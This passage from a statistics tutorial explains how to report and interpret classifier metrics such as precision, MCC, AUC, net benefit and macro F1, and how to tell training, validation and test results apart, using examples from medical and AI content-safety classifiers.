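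Harmful responses seem to be much rarer. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade real ChatGPT conversations for nine kinds of disallowed content. For GPT-5.4, the nine rates add up to about 274 per 100,000 responses, or 0.27%. The share of responses with any disallowed content may be lower, because a response that fell into two categories counted twice.

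The table shows the filter's projected precision at these rates and at an assumed prevalence of 1% for requests in ordinary use. The projections use an assumed false positive rate of exactly 5%, the highest the threshold allowed.

| Messages | Share that are harmful | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the test set | 46.3% | 93% |
| Requests, at the model-comparison site's rate | 3.65% | 37% |
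| Requests, assumed for ordinary use | 1% | 14% |
| Responses in the test set | 24.0% | 85% |
| Responses, at the ChatGPT rate | 0.27% | 5% |

If 1% of requests are harmful, as assumed, 100,000 requests would produce about 5,740 flags, of which 790 would be correct. Human reviewers would have to read about seven flagged requests to find a harmful one. That may still be worthwhile, since they would have to read about 100 requests picked at random. The flags would be a bad basis for blocking users automatically.

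These projections could well be too pessimistic. The safe requests in the test set included borderline ones, which are more likely to cause false positives than the everyday questions that make up most real traffic. If the false positive rate in ordinary use were 1% and the filter caught the same share of harmful requests, 44% of flags would be correct instead of 14%. Ovalle and colleagues warn that false positive rates may differ in production, and they advise users to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations. The prevalence figures are also rough, because they come from other classifiers with different definitions of harm.

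But precision this low does occur in practice. Zeng and colleagues also ran a list of text patterns meant to detect identity-based hate aimed at the assistant. It flagged only about one message in 10,000, so its false positive rate was tiny. But when a language model checked 76 of the flagged messages, it classified only one as a true positive.

### What the matrix leaves out

A confusion matrix describes only one threshold, so it doesn't show that two classifiers with similar results there can perform very differently at another. Ovalle and colleagues compared their filter with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose language model given the same requests to judge. When each could flag up to 10% of the safe requests, the filter caught 1,310 of the 1,479 harmful ones and DeepSeek caught 1,291. With a limit of 5%, the filter caught 1,162 and DeepSeek only 689. DeepSeek's scores cluster near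 0 and 1, so any threshold strict enough to meet the lower limit also discarded many correct detections.

*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) found a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning before they classify a text. The reasoning improved overall accuracy, but it cut one safety classifier's sensitivity from 40.0% to 13.8% when the threshold was set to allow 1% false positives.

The scores can also show whether poor results come from the classifier or from the way its scores become decisions. Tuzhykov tested a commercial filter on English messages about gambling harm, and it recommended no action on 14.4% of the harmful ones. Its risk scores separated the harmful messages perfectly from the harmless ones, so a suitable threshold on that score would have caught every harmful message with no false alarms. A reader with only the matrix couldn't see this and might conclude that the filter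 couldn't recognize the messages it missed.

The matrix also contains no information about calibration, meaning how accurate the scores are as probabilities. In a well-calibrated classifier, about 80% of the cases with a score of 0.8 are positive. Suppose someone took a well-calibrated classifier with a threshold of 0.5 and changed every score above the threshold to 0.99 and all the others to 0.01. The confusion matrix would stay the same, but a doctor who used the new scores to tell patients their risk would badly mislead many of them.

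A single matrix for all cases hides differences between subgroups. The Iris filter caught 78.6% of harmful requests overall, but 88.3% of those about grooming and coercive control and only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. Authors can show these differences by printing a matrix for each group that matters, as long as the groups are large enough for the rates to be reliable.

Finally, the counts don't identify which cases the classifier got wrong, so readers can't check whether those cases were labelled correctly. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports that the safety classifier's developers reviewed 1,420 of its apparent errors on their English benchmark. They concluded that 77% of the apparent false negatives were harmless texts wrongly labelled harmful, compared with 3% of the apparent false positives that were harmful texts wrongly labelled harmless. Developers have an interest in blaming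 the labels, but outsiders would need the texts to dispute that conclusion.

The same gap makes it hard to tell whether two classifiers would work well together. If each misses 20 of the same 100 diseased patients, they may have missed the same 20 people or two groups with no overlap. A hospital running both would gain no sensitivity if the missed patients were the same, but would find all 100 if there were no overlap. Each classifier's confusion matrix is the same in both cases, so readers need the individual predictions to tell which one applies.

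## Reporting several metrics and how each was computed

Different metrics can rank the same two classifiers in opposite orders. *Performance metrics in machine learning* gives an example with 10,000 cases, of which 100 are positive. A screening model finds 80 of the positives and raises 495 false alarms. A rule that labels every case negative finds no positives and raises no false alarms.

| | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | MCC |
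|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always negative | 0.990 | 0.500 | undefined | 0 | undefined |
| Screening model | 0.949 | 0.875 | 0.139 | 0.237 | 0.321 |

The rule has the higher accuracy because it makes 100 errors and the model makes 515. Balanced accuracy reverses the order because it divides misses by the 100 positives and false alarms by the 9,900 negatives, so one miss counts as much as 99 false alarms. Neither weighting necessarily reflects how harmful each error is in practice. The model has 80 fewer misses but 495 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if a miss is more than about 6.2 times as bad as a false alarm.

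The choice of metric can also change the ranking of serious competitors. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* re-scores a 2017 contest in which 37 teams sorted tweets into positive, negative and neutral. The organizers ranked the systems by macro recall, the plain average of the recall for each class, and two systems tied for first with 68.1%. The fifth-place system had a macro recall of 66.9%, but its accuracy of 66.4% was higher than either winner's. Its recall was also more even across classes, ranging from 64% to 70%, while one winner's ranged from 51% to 88%. Someone who didn't know what mix of tweets to expect might reasonably prefer the fifth-place system.

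### How metrics respond to the mix of cases

The next table shows the scores of a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, as in the example of the 1,000 patients, at two levels of prevalence. The last two columns show whether each metric uses TN and whether it changes if researchers call the other class positive.

| Metric | Prevalence 50% | Prevalence 0.1% | Uses TN | Changes if the classes are swapped |
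|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.850 | 0.900 | Yes | No |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.850 | 0.850 | Yes | No |
| Precision | 0.889 | 0.008 | No | Yes |
| F1 | 0.842 | 0.016 | No | Yes |
| MCC | 0.704 | 0.074 | Yes | No |

An F1 of 0.84 in one paper and 0.02 in another could therefore come from the same classifier.

The choice of positive class matters most for F1. A rule that labels everything positive has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so its F1 is 2π/(1 + π). *M-ArtAgent* (2026), which describes a system for detecting influence between artists, reports this baseline for its evenly split benchmark, with an F1 of 66.7% but a balanced accuracy of 50%. At a prevalence of 90%, the same rule would have an F1 of 94.7%, but if the other class were counted as positive, the same predictions would have an F1 of 0.

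Leaving out TN can also hide a failure. *Performance metrics in machine learning* keeps TP at 90 and both FN and FP at 10, then varies TN. F1 ignores TN, so it stays at 0.900. When TN is 0, the classifier has wrongly flagged every negative case, and MCC is −0.100. When TN is 10,000, MCC is 0.899. Ignoring TN makes more sense for a search engine, because users don't care how many irrelevant pages it left out.

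AUC doesn't depend on prevalence if the scores within each class keep the same distribution, but average precision does. Average precision is the mean of the precision at each threshold, weighted by the increase in recall from the previous threshold. When the same source repeated every negative case in a balanced test set 99 times, AUC stayed at 0.866 and average precision fell from 0.884 to 0.354.

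Sensitivity and specificity can also change with prevalence, as in the earlier comparison of a specialist clinic with mass screening. *Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025) modelled populations in which the causes of a disease became more or less common. Sensitivity and specificity changed in every scenario, and in one of them precision was the stable metric. Similarly, if a test flags smokers, and smokers have the same risk in two towns but are more common in one, the test has the same precision in both towns but higher sensitivity in the town with more smokers.

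### MCC and its critics

Chicco and Jurman (2023), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) should replace the ROC AUC*, argue that MCC should be the standard metric for two-class problems. They want a classifier to do well on sensitivity, specificity, precision and negative predictive value, which is the share of cases called negative that truly are negative. A high MCC guarantees that all four are high, while a high F1 guarantees only sensitivity and precision. The reason is an identity:

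MCC² = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × (precision + negative predictive value − 1)

Neither bracket can exceed 1, so when MCC is positive, each bracket must be at least MCC², and so must each of the four rates. An MCC of 0.9 therefore guarantees that all four rates are at least 0.81, but an MCC of 0.5 guarantees only that they are above 0.25.

Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021) also argue for MCC over balanced accuracy in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*. The screening model above, for example, has a balanced accuracy of 0.875, but only 14% of its alarms are correct and its MCC is 0.321.

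To argue against AUC, Chicco and Jurman trained classifiers on three sets of medical records. For hepatitis C patients, AUC was 0.781, but precision was almost zero and MCC was 0.135. For kidney patients, AUC was 0.875, but MCC was only 0.128 because specificity was low.

These comparisons are weaker evidence against AUC than they appear, because Chicco and Jurman computed MCC at a fixed threshold of 0.5. If sensitivity + specificity − 1 is at most J at every threshold, AUC is at most 1/2 + J − J²/2, which is 0.875 when J is 0.5. The kidney classifier's AUC is high enough that some threshold must give a balanced accuracy of at least 0.75, so its low MCC may be due more to the choice of threshold than to the scores.

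Critics object to the way MCC treats errors. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) rewrites it in a form equivalent to

MCC = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × √(π(1 − π) / (q(1 − q)))

where q is the share of cases that the classifier calls positive. The square root grows as q moves away from one half, so MCC can rise just because the classifier's decisions are more lopsided. For the 1,000 patients, the original classifier has a sensitivity of 0.80, a specificity of 0.90 and an MCC of 0.559. Another classifier with a sensitivity of 0.71 and a specificity of 0.99 would have the same balanced accuracy but an MCC of 0.774. It would miss 29 patients instead of 20 and raise 9 false alarms instead of 90. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the classifier with the higher MCC does more harm.

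Chicco and Jurman could reply that 89% of its alarms are correct, compared with 47% for the original, and that MCC is meant to reflect this. But how much correct alarms matter relative to missed patients depends on the use, and MCC doesn't account for that. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* therefore prefers expected cost, the average cost per case, and notes that Chicco and Jurman's original comparison of MCC with F1 and accuracy left it out.

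Chicco and Jurman accept that MCC depends on prevalence. For any fixed sensitivity and specificity below 1, MCC approaches 0 as positive cases become very rare. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* adds that the general version of MCC can rise when a classifier makes more errors, though only if there are more than two classes.

Lovell and colleagues traced the common statement that MCC is "generally regarded" as a balanced measure, or as one of the best, to anonymous Wikipedia edits from 2007 onwards. That is a good reason to ignore the phrase, but it isn't evidence against MCC's mathematical properties.

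### Choosing a metric for each problem

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Methods* in 2024) provides a procedure for choosing metrics in image analysis rather than recommending a single metric. A large international group of specialists developed it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer successive rounds of questions until they reach a consensus.

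Users first write a "problem fingerprint" that records what matters in the application, what the target objects look like, how unbalanced the data are and what kinds of output the algorithm can produce. A decision tree then leads from the fingerprint to a set of suitable metrics, with warnings about common mistakes.

One such mistake is to treat the problem as the wrong kind of task. If doctors need to find every tumour but researchers score the share of pixels labelled correctly, a program can miss a small tumour with almost no effect on its score. Another is to ignore the structure of the data, for instance by treating several images of one patient as separate cases.

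The group overlaps with others in this dispute. Chicco and Jurman point out that the group includes MCC among its standard measures. Its members also included several statisticians who prefer net benefit.

### Calibration and net benefit

In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024), some of those statisticians assess 32 measures for classifiers that estimate a patient's probability of disease. They advise against 15 of the measures, including accuracy, F1 and MCC.

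Their main test is whether a measure is proper, meaning that no other set of probabilities can be expected to score better than the correct ones. Accuracy fails this test for most thresholds. Suppose that doctors operate on anyone with a risk of at least 10%, and that a group of patients has a true risk of 20%. A classifier that correctly gives them a score of 0.20 calls them all positive and misclassifies 80% of them. One that wrongly gives them 0.05 calls them all negative and misclassifies only 20%, so its accuracy is higher.

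They also want a measure either to describe only statistical performance or to account properly for the costs of errors. F1 is the only one of the 32 measures to fail both tests, because leaving out true negatives introduces an unstated judgement about costs.

Van Calster and colleagues recommend checking calibration, the accuracy of the scores as probabilities. The usual check is a calibration plot, which shows the observed share of positive cases against the predicted probability. A single summary number can miss some miscalibration, since a classifier may overestimate high risks and underestimate low ones. AUC doesn't measure calibration at all. Dividing every probability by 100 would leave AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the 10% threshold for surgery.

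To judge whether a classifier improves decisions, they use net benefit:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of cases and t is the threshold. Doctors choose t by deciding how many unnecessary interventions they would accept for each necessary one. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false positives for each true positive, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive.

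They apply this to ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, 434 with malignant tumours, a 10% threshold gave 414 true positives, 164 false positives, 20 false negatives and 296 true negatives. Net benefit was 414/894 − (164/894)/9 = 0.443. Giving everyone advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428, compared with 0 for giving it to no one. Compared with giving everyone advanced surgery, using the model would miss 20 malignant tumours but spare 296 women advanced surgery they didn't need. Since nine false positives count as much as one true positive, sparing those 296 women is worth about 33 true positives, more than the 20 lost.

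If the threshold t equals the cost c in the earlier formula for average cost R, net benefit is π − R/(1 − c). Net benefit and average cost therefore rank classifiers in the same order on one test set at one threshold. Expected cost differs in practice because users search for the threshold with the lowest cost instead of calculating it from the costs. For ADNEX, the search gave a threshold of 6%, whereas the calculation gave 10%.

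Van Calster and colleagues then adjusted ADNEX because it had underestimated risk; 23% more tumours were malignant than it had predicted. The adjustment made its probabilities more accurate, but accuracy, F1 and MCC at the 10% threshold all fell markedly. They fitted the adjustment to the same women they tested it on, so the true improvement is probably smaller, but the example still shows that these metrics can fall when the probabilities improve.

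The final version, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), keeps the same four recommendations: AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit over a range of thresholds, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for patients with and without the disease.

Flores and colleagues are also concerned with costs but prefer proper scores such as the Brier score, which they adapt to cover only a plausible range of thresholds. The adapted score gives a single number for ranking classifiers. A decision curve instead plots net benefit against the threshold, so a hospital can find the result for its own threshold.

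Some researchers now report net benefit without making that choice of threshold. *Cite What You Explore* (2026), which predicts eight diseases from medical records, reports net benefit at three thresholds and compares its models with a policy of reviewing every patient. The thresholds lie below, near and above the prevalence in the test data, but prevalence does not determine how many needless reviews are acceptable.

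### Where the sides disagree

Much of the dispute comes from differences in what each measure takes as its input and how it weighs errors.

| Measure | What it evaluates | How it weighs errors | When positive cases become rarer |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Decisions at one threshold | FP and FN equally, TN ignored | Falls |
| MCC | Decisions at one threshold | Weights depend on the data and the decisions | Falls towards 0 when they are very rare |
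| AUC | The order of the scores | No costs | Stays the same if scores within each class do |
| Net benefit | Decisions at a threshold set from costs | FP counts t/(1 − t) times as much as TP | Cannot exceed the prevalence |
| Brier score | Probabilities | Averages over possible costs | Changes |

Prevalence is easy to confuse with the seriousness of errors. *Benchmarking graph-based models for in-silico toxicity prediction in drug discovery* (2026) uses MCC as its main metric because accuracy and AUC can stay "artificially high" when toxic compounds are rare. Van Calster and colleagues reject this criticism of AUC. They argue that it correctly measures how well the scores separate the classes, and that the rarity of a disease doesn't determine how bad it is to miss it. Both points can be true, because a classifier can rank cases well and have a high AUC even when most of its alarms are false.

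The choice of metric also depends on the classifier's output and use. A program that returns only "toxic" or "safe" has no probabilities to calibrate, and a public benchmark may have no particular user who could set a threshold by weighing false positives against false negatives. MCC is a defensible summary for such a benchmark if every classifier is scored on the same test set. A hospital choosing whom to operate on has to weigh missed cases against unnecessary operations, so the case for net benefit is much stronger. Van Calster and colleagues limit their advice to medical decisions and make no claim about tasks such as finding lesions in an image, where true negatives may have no clear definition.

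### Averages over several classes

With more than two classes, a single name such as F1 can refer to several different averages. In another example from *Performance metrics in machine learning*, a classifier sorts 1,000 cases into classes of 800, 150 and 50, with F1 scores of 0.944, 0.733 and 0.444. There are three common ways to combine them:

| Average | How to compute it | Result |
|---|---|---|
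| Micro F1 | Add up TP, FP and FN over the classes, then compute F1 | 0.890 |
| Macro F1 | Take the plain average of the three F1 scores | 0.707 |
| Weighted F1 | Weight each F1 score by the size of its class | 0.888 |

When each case has one true and one predicted class, micro F1 equals accuracy, so a paper that reports both gives the same number twice. Every error is a false positive for one class and a false negative for another, so the total FP and the total FN both equal the number of errors.

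Even "macro F1" has two meanings, as Opitz and Burst (2019) show in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*. Some researchers compute F1 for each class and average the results. Others average precision and recall over the classes first, then take the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the 1,000 patients, treating each class as positive in turn gives:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased | 0.471 | 0.800 | 0.593 |
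| Healthy | 0.976 | 0.900 | 0.936 |
| Average | 0.723 | 0.850 | 0.765 |

The first method gives 0.765. The second gives 2 × 0.723 × 0.850 / (0.723 + 0.850) = 0.782.

The second result is never lower than the first, and the gap can approach 0.5. In Opitz and Burst's most extreme example, a classifier correctly labels all 100 cases of one class but only 100 of the 10,100 cases of the other. Each class has an F1 of about 0.02, so the first method gives about 0.02. Average precision and recall are both 0.505, so the second method gives 0.505. The two methods can also rank classifiers differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the first because the second can give high scores to classifiers that strongly favour one class.

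Both definitions are in use. *Revisiting Sentiment Analysis for Software Engineering* (2023) averages the F1 scores, while *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020) describes the harmonic mean of the averages. The formula printed in the 2020 paper mistakenly inverts the two terms in the denominator and would give 0.480 for the table above.

*A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* found that only 10 of 42 shared-task overview papers from the years up to 2024 gave a formula for their metric. One team in a 2023 contest reported developing its system with one version of macro F1 before learning that the organizers used the other. *Performance metrics in machine learning* still includes the averaging rule in its 2026 reporting checklist.

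The unit that researchers count can matter just as much. The same tutorial has an example with 700 recorded segments from ten people. The classifier labels 85.7% of the segments correctly, but only seven of the ten people when the majority of each person's segments decides that person's label. A few people with many segments account for most of the difference.

### Undefined values and software settings

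Some metrics can be undefined, as precision is when a classifier never predicts the positive class. According to *Performance metrics in machine learning*, scikit-learn then returns 0 with a warning by default, but users can set it to return 1 or "not a number" instead. If a classifier never predicts one of ten classes, using 1 instead of 0 for that class's precision would raise macro precision by 0.1, even though the predictions are the same.

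The list of classes can also change macro F1. In one small example, macro F1 was 0.667 when the software inferred the classes from the data, and 0.444 when the user specified a third class that didn't occur. The sum of the per-class F1 scores was the same, but the software divided it by three instead of two.

MCC is undefined for a classifier that gives every case the same label, and scikit-learn returns 0 in that case. *M-ArtAgent* also uses 0 for its always-positive rule, and says so. This is sensible because such a rule is no more informative than guessing, but readers should know that the 0 is a convention and not the result of the formula.

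Software can also summarize a precision–recall curve in different ways. With scores rounded to seven distinct values, average precision was 0.230, while joining the points with straight lines gave an area of 0.412. Authors can make clear which method they used by naming the function, the library version and any settings they changed.

### How the threshold was chosen

Every metric based on a confusion matrix also depends on the rule that set the threshold. *Performance metrics in machine learning* applies five rules to the same scores, choosing each threshold on 2,000 validation cases and then testing it on 2,000 others. Prevalence is 10%, and a missed case counts 20 times as much as a false alarm.

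| Rule | Threshold | Sensitivity | Precision | F1 | Cost per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.500 | 0.820 | 0.603 | 0.695 | 414.0 |
| Highest sensitivity + specificity | 0.415 | 0.890 | 0.503 | 0.643 | 308.0 |
| Highest F1 | 0.568 | 0.780 | 0.700 | 0.738 | 473.5 |
| Sensitivity of at least 0.95 | 0.280 | 0.950 | 0.353 | 0.515 | 274.0 |
| Lowest cost | 0.353 | 0.920 | 0.435 | 0.591 | 279.5 |

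The threshold with the highest F1 also had the highest cost. The threshold chosen to minimize cost on the validation set had the second-lowest cost on the test set, close to the lowest. This can easily happen because the two sets contain different cases. Choosing the threshold on the test set would have introduced the selection bias described earlier. A paper therefore needs to report the threshold, the rule and data used to choose it, and any assumed costs.

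With calibrated probabilities, a cost ratio of 20 to 1 would put the best threshold at 1/21, or about 0.05. The search gave 0.353, which suggests that these scores are not calibrated. A threshold set from the costs alone would have flagged far too many cases.

A threshold chosen for one prevalence may also be wrong for another. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) reports simulations in which the threshold with the highest F1 for a moderately good model rose from about 0.55 to 0.99 as prevalence fell from 1% to one in a million. Adding positive cases to a validation set can cause the same problem.

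### Picking the winner afterwards

One objection to reporting many metrics is that authors can pick whichever one favours their classifier. If a new classifier were no better than an old one, and each of ten metrics favoured one or the other by an independent coin toss, the new classifier would win on at least one metric 99.9% of the time. The true chance is lower because real metrics are computed from the same predictions and tend to agree, but the reversals that Hand and colleagues found show that they can still disagree.

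Reporting fewer metrics doesn't prevent selective reporting. An author can still compute ten and publish only the most favorable one, and readers can't see the other nine. If the paper includes all ten, they can at least see that the classifier outperformed the others on only one.

Naming one primary metric before running the test is a better safeguard. *Performance metrics in machine learning* suggests starting points for different goals, such as sensitivity at a fixed threshold for screening, precision at the expected prevalence for confirming a diagnosis, and the Brier score or log loss (both proper scores) for probabilities. Van Calster and colleagues recommend publishing the study protocol in advance and sharing code and data where possible to prevent what they call "performance hacking".

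It matters when the primary metric was chosen. The toxicity benchmark names MCC as its primary metric and gives reasons, but a statement published with the results can't show that the choice was made before the results were known. An advance plan also has to specify how the metric will be computed. "We will compare macro F1" still lets authors choose between two formulas, several threshold rules and different treatments of undefined values.

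Shared tasks have an advantage here because the organizers, who are not competing, can announce the metric and publish the scoring code before teams submit predictions. When there is no strong reason to prefer one metric, *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* suggests choosing several and accepting more than one winner. This is fair to systems with different strengths, provided the organizers choose the metrics before they see the results.

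## Training, validation, test or all labelled data: what each result measures

A classifier's score depends on which labelled cases the researchers counted, as well as on the metric, formula and threshold. The same classifier can have an accuracy of 1.00 on its training set and 0.70 on its test set. The table shows what each kind of result describes and how far a reader can trust it as an estimate of performance on new cases.

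| Result | Cases scored | What it describes | As an estimate for new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Those the classifier learned from | How well it fits them | Too high, often by a lot |
| Validation | Those used to choose the classifier | The winner of a search | Too high, especially after a long search on few cases |
| Test | Those kept out of training and every choice | One finished classifier | Right on average, but chance can push it either way |
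| All-data | Every labelled case | A mixture of training and other results | Too high, by an amount that depends on the split |

### Training results

Some classifiers fit their training cases perfectly even when there is nothing to learn. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each case the label of the most similar case in its training set. For a training case, that is the case itself, so training accuracy is 1.00 unless two identical cases have different labels. Training accuracy would still be 1.00 if coin tosses had decided the labels, but accuracy on new cases would be about 0.50.

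Neural networks can also classify nearly all of their training cases correctly. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) trained eight network designs on each of five benchmarks and scored them on the same cases used for training. Accuracy was 100% on both image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on the three language tasks.

A training result is still useful alongside a validation result, and Cao, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *AI and Machine Learning Terminology in Medicine, Psychology, and Social Sciences*, advise authors to report both. If a classifier for two equally common classes gets nearly every training case right but only half of the validation cases, it has memorized its training set. If it does badly on both, the more likely cause is uninformative data, wrong labels or a model that is too simple.

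### All-data results

Suppose that researchers have 1,000 labelled cases, train on 800 and keep 200 for testing. The classifier gets all 800 training cases right but only 140 of the 200 test cases. Its accuracy on all the labelled cases is

(800 × 1.00 + 200 × 0.70) / 1,000 = 940 / 1,000 = 0.94

More generally, if training cases make up a share w of the data,

all-data accuracy = w × training accuracy + (1 − w) × accuracy on the other cases

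The result therefore depends on the proportions of the split as well as on the classifier. With the same two accuracies, an even split would give 0.85 instead of 0.94.

An all-data result can also put classifiers in the wrong order. A second classifier might get 680 of the 800 training cases right (0.85) and 160 of the 200 test cases (0.80). It is the better choice for new cases, but its all-data accuracy is 0.84, lower than the first classifier's. Ranking by all-data accuracy favours classifiers that memorize the training cases, especially when those cases make up a large share of the data.

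Readers can often tell from the confusion matrix when a result mixes test cases with other data. If a paper describes a test set of 200 cases, the cells of its test matrix should add up to 200. A matrix with TP = 70, FN = 30, FP = 30 and TN = 870 adds up to 1,000, so it must include cases from outside the test set. Readers could not detect this from the accuracy of 0.94 alone, or from a matrix printed only in percentages.

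The counts also give a lower bound on test accuracy. This matrix contains 60 errors. If all of them were among the 200 test cases, test accuracy would be 140 / 200 = 0.70, and it would be higher if some were training cases. For a flexible classifier that makes almost no errors on its training data, test accuracy will be close to this lower bound.

A confusion matrix can total 1,000 even if the classifier wasn't scored on its own training cases. In cross-validation, the matrices from all the folds add up to 1,000, but each prediction comes from a classifier that didn't train on that case. If the classifier was trained on other data, all 1,000 cases are test cases. Readers have to check the description of the method to find out which applies.

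A model that combines others trained on different splits can be tested partly on data that helped train it, which makes its score partly an all-data result. Kolonin and Arinicheva (2025), in *Interpretable recognition of cognitive distortions in natural language texts*, built lists of phrases that signal unhelpful patterns of thought, such as assuming the worst. They learned three sets of lists from overlapping parts of the data, with an average macro F1 of 0.46. A combined model, which kept only the phrases that appeared in all three sets, scored 0.68 on the same splits. The researchers attributed the higher score to leakage, because test cases from one split had helped to train the models from others.

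They then removed about 90% of the phrases by hand and added others from an earlier dictionary and from ChatGPT. This version scored 0.58 on the splits, and they recommend it for practical use. But some of its phrases still came from the cases it was scored on, so its score isn't comparable with the 0.38 that their best ordinary model achieved on held-out texts.

### Validation results and the best of many models

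Picking the classifier with the best validation score inflates that score, as explained earlier, and a short calculation shows by how much.

Suppose 20 models all have a true accuracy of 0.80 and researchers score each on 200 validation cases. Each score has a standard deviation of √(0.80 × 0.20 / 200) = 0.028 due to chance. If the models' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores is on average about 1.87 standard deviations above 0.80. The top model's expected validation score is therefore 0.80 + 1.87 × 0.028, or about 0.85. On new cases, it would score 0.80 on average.

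The next table gives the expected inflation, in percentage points, for other numbers of models and cases. It assumes independent errors and a true accuracy of 0.80 throughout, and uses the normal approximation.

| Validation cases | Best of 5 models | Best of 20 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| 2,000 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The inflation depends more on the number of cases than on the number of models. Going from 5 models to 100 roughly doubles it, while going from 200 cases to 10,000 divides it by about seven.

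Real models tend to misclassify the same difficult cases, which makes the inflation smaller. If every pair of scores has a correlation of ρ, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.75 halves it, so the best of the 20 models would score about 0.83. Inflation also shrinks when one candidate is clearly better than the rest. If one model had a true accuracy of 0.90 and the other 19 had 0.80, the better model would nearly always get the highest score, and that score would be close to 0.90 on average.

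Every threshold, random seed and stopping point that the researchers compared on the validation cases counts as a candidate in this calculation, even when the kind of model is the same. Readers therefore need to know how many candidates the researchers compared, as well as the best score.

Card, Schwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose a way to report both. Researchers who try settings at random already have a list of validation scores, one for each trial. From that list they can estimate the best score that a search of n trials would be expected to find:

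expected best of n = Σ v × (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the distinct scores v, and P is the share of trials that scored at or below v, or strictly below it. With four trials that scored 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, the expected best of one is their mean, 0.775. The expected best of two is 0.806, and the expected best of four is 0.831. The last figure is below 0.85 because the formula treats the four scores as a sample, and another four trials might not include a score that high.

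Plotting this value against n shows whether a method scores higher only because it was given more trials. On a task of sorting film-review sentences into five grades of sentiment, Card and colleagues gave 50 trials each to a neural network and to logistic regression, a much simpler method. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than ten trials, and the network did with more. They also estimated how many trials were needed to match the published accuracies of four models from one earlier paper. The estimates ranged from 2 for the simplest baseline to 20 for the model that paper proposed.

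The curve allows a fairer comparison, but it is made of validation scores and so has the same upward bias.

### Test results

A test result estimates how often one finished classifier would be right about further cases from the same source. With 140 correct out of 200, the estimate is 0.70 and the 95% Wilson interval is 0.63 to 0.76. Chance affects a test result as much as a validation score, but it doesn't favour a higher or lower result, because nobody picked the classifier for doing well on these cases.

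The test result can be slightly too low for the version that people eventually use, because researchers often retrain the classifier on all 1,000 cases after the test, and more training data usually helps. They then have no labelled cases left to test the new version on, so they have to use the earlier result as an estimate of its performance.

A more serious limitation is that the test data come from the same source as the training data. If all 1,000 patients attended one hospital, the 200 held out at random share its scanners, referral habits and way of recording diagnoses with the other 800. Cao and colleagues reserve the term "external validation" for results on an independent data set, usually from another group of people or another region, and use "prospective validation" for results on data collected later than the training data. A classifier that does well on the held-out 200 may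 do worse on either kind of data.

### Two meanings of "validation"

"Validation accuracy" in a paper can mean accuracy on the data used to tune the classifier or on the data used to test the finished one. In *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"* (2020), Kim, Jang and colleagues examined 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images, most of them published in 2018. The papers came from two earlier systematic reviews, and all of them used "validation" for some step in developing the classifier. The word meant tuning, its usual sense in machine learning, in 118 papers, testing the finished classifier in 74, and both in 9.

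One paper describes 400 cases for training, 45 for validation and 95 for an independent test. Another used a training set, a "tuning set" to select the best model, and a "validation set" to evaluate it. The selection bias calculated above would affect the first paper's validation score but not the second's.

The word "validation" also didn't reliably show whether a paper had a proper test. Of the 201 papers, 68 had no held-out test data, yet 23 of these used "validation" for evaluating the finished classifier, either alone or alongside tuning. A reader from medicine, where validating a test normally means confirming that it works, could easily mistake a tuning score for a final result, though Kim and colleagues didn't measure whether readers were misled.

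Researchers have proposed several ways out, and the proposals conflict:

| Usage | Cases for choosing settings | Cases for the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning convention | Validation set | Test set |
| A proposal from medical imaging | Tuning set | Validation test set |
| Cao and colleagues, for medicine, psychology and social science | Part of the training data | Named by type, such as 5-fold cross-validation or external validation |

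Kim and colleagues suggest that journals outside machine learning could recommend the machine-learning sense. Five years later, Cao and colleagues recommended almost the opposite for their fields. They advise against "testing" because most studies in those fields analyse existing data, and "test" suggests an independent data collection that few of them have. They recommend "holdout validation" or "5-fold cross-validation" for a study that divides one data set.

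The advice makes sense within those fields, since it forces authors to say what kind of evaluation they did. But it gives "validation" the meaning that machine-learning researchers reserve for "test", so a paper read by both groups will confuse one of them. Kim and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a single usage, and say authors should at least define the word early on. A plain description works in every field, such as "We trained on 3,000 patients, chose the model and threshold on 1,000 others, and scored the result once on the remaining 1,000."

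Machine-learning researchers don't always follow their own convention. Fregonara and colleagues point out that the published code for three well-known image classifiers, DeiT, BEiT and MAE, labels validation-set results as "test" results. One reason is that some benchmark organizers keep the official test labels secret, so researchers use the public validation set for their final results, often after using it to choose their settings.

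### Papers that leave the split unclear

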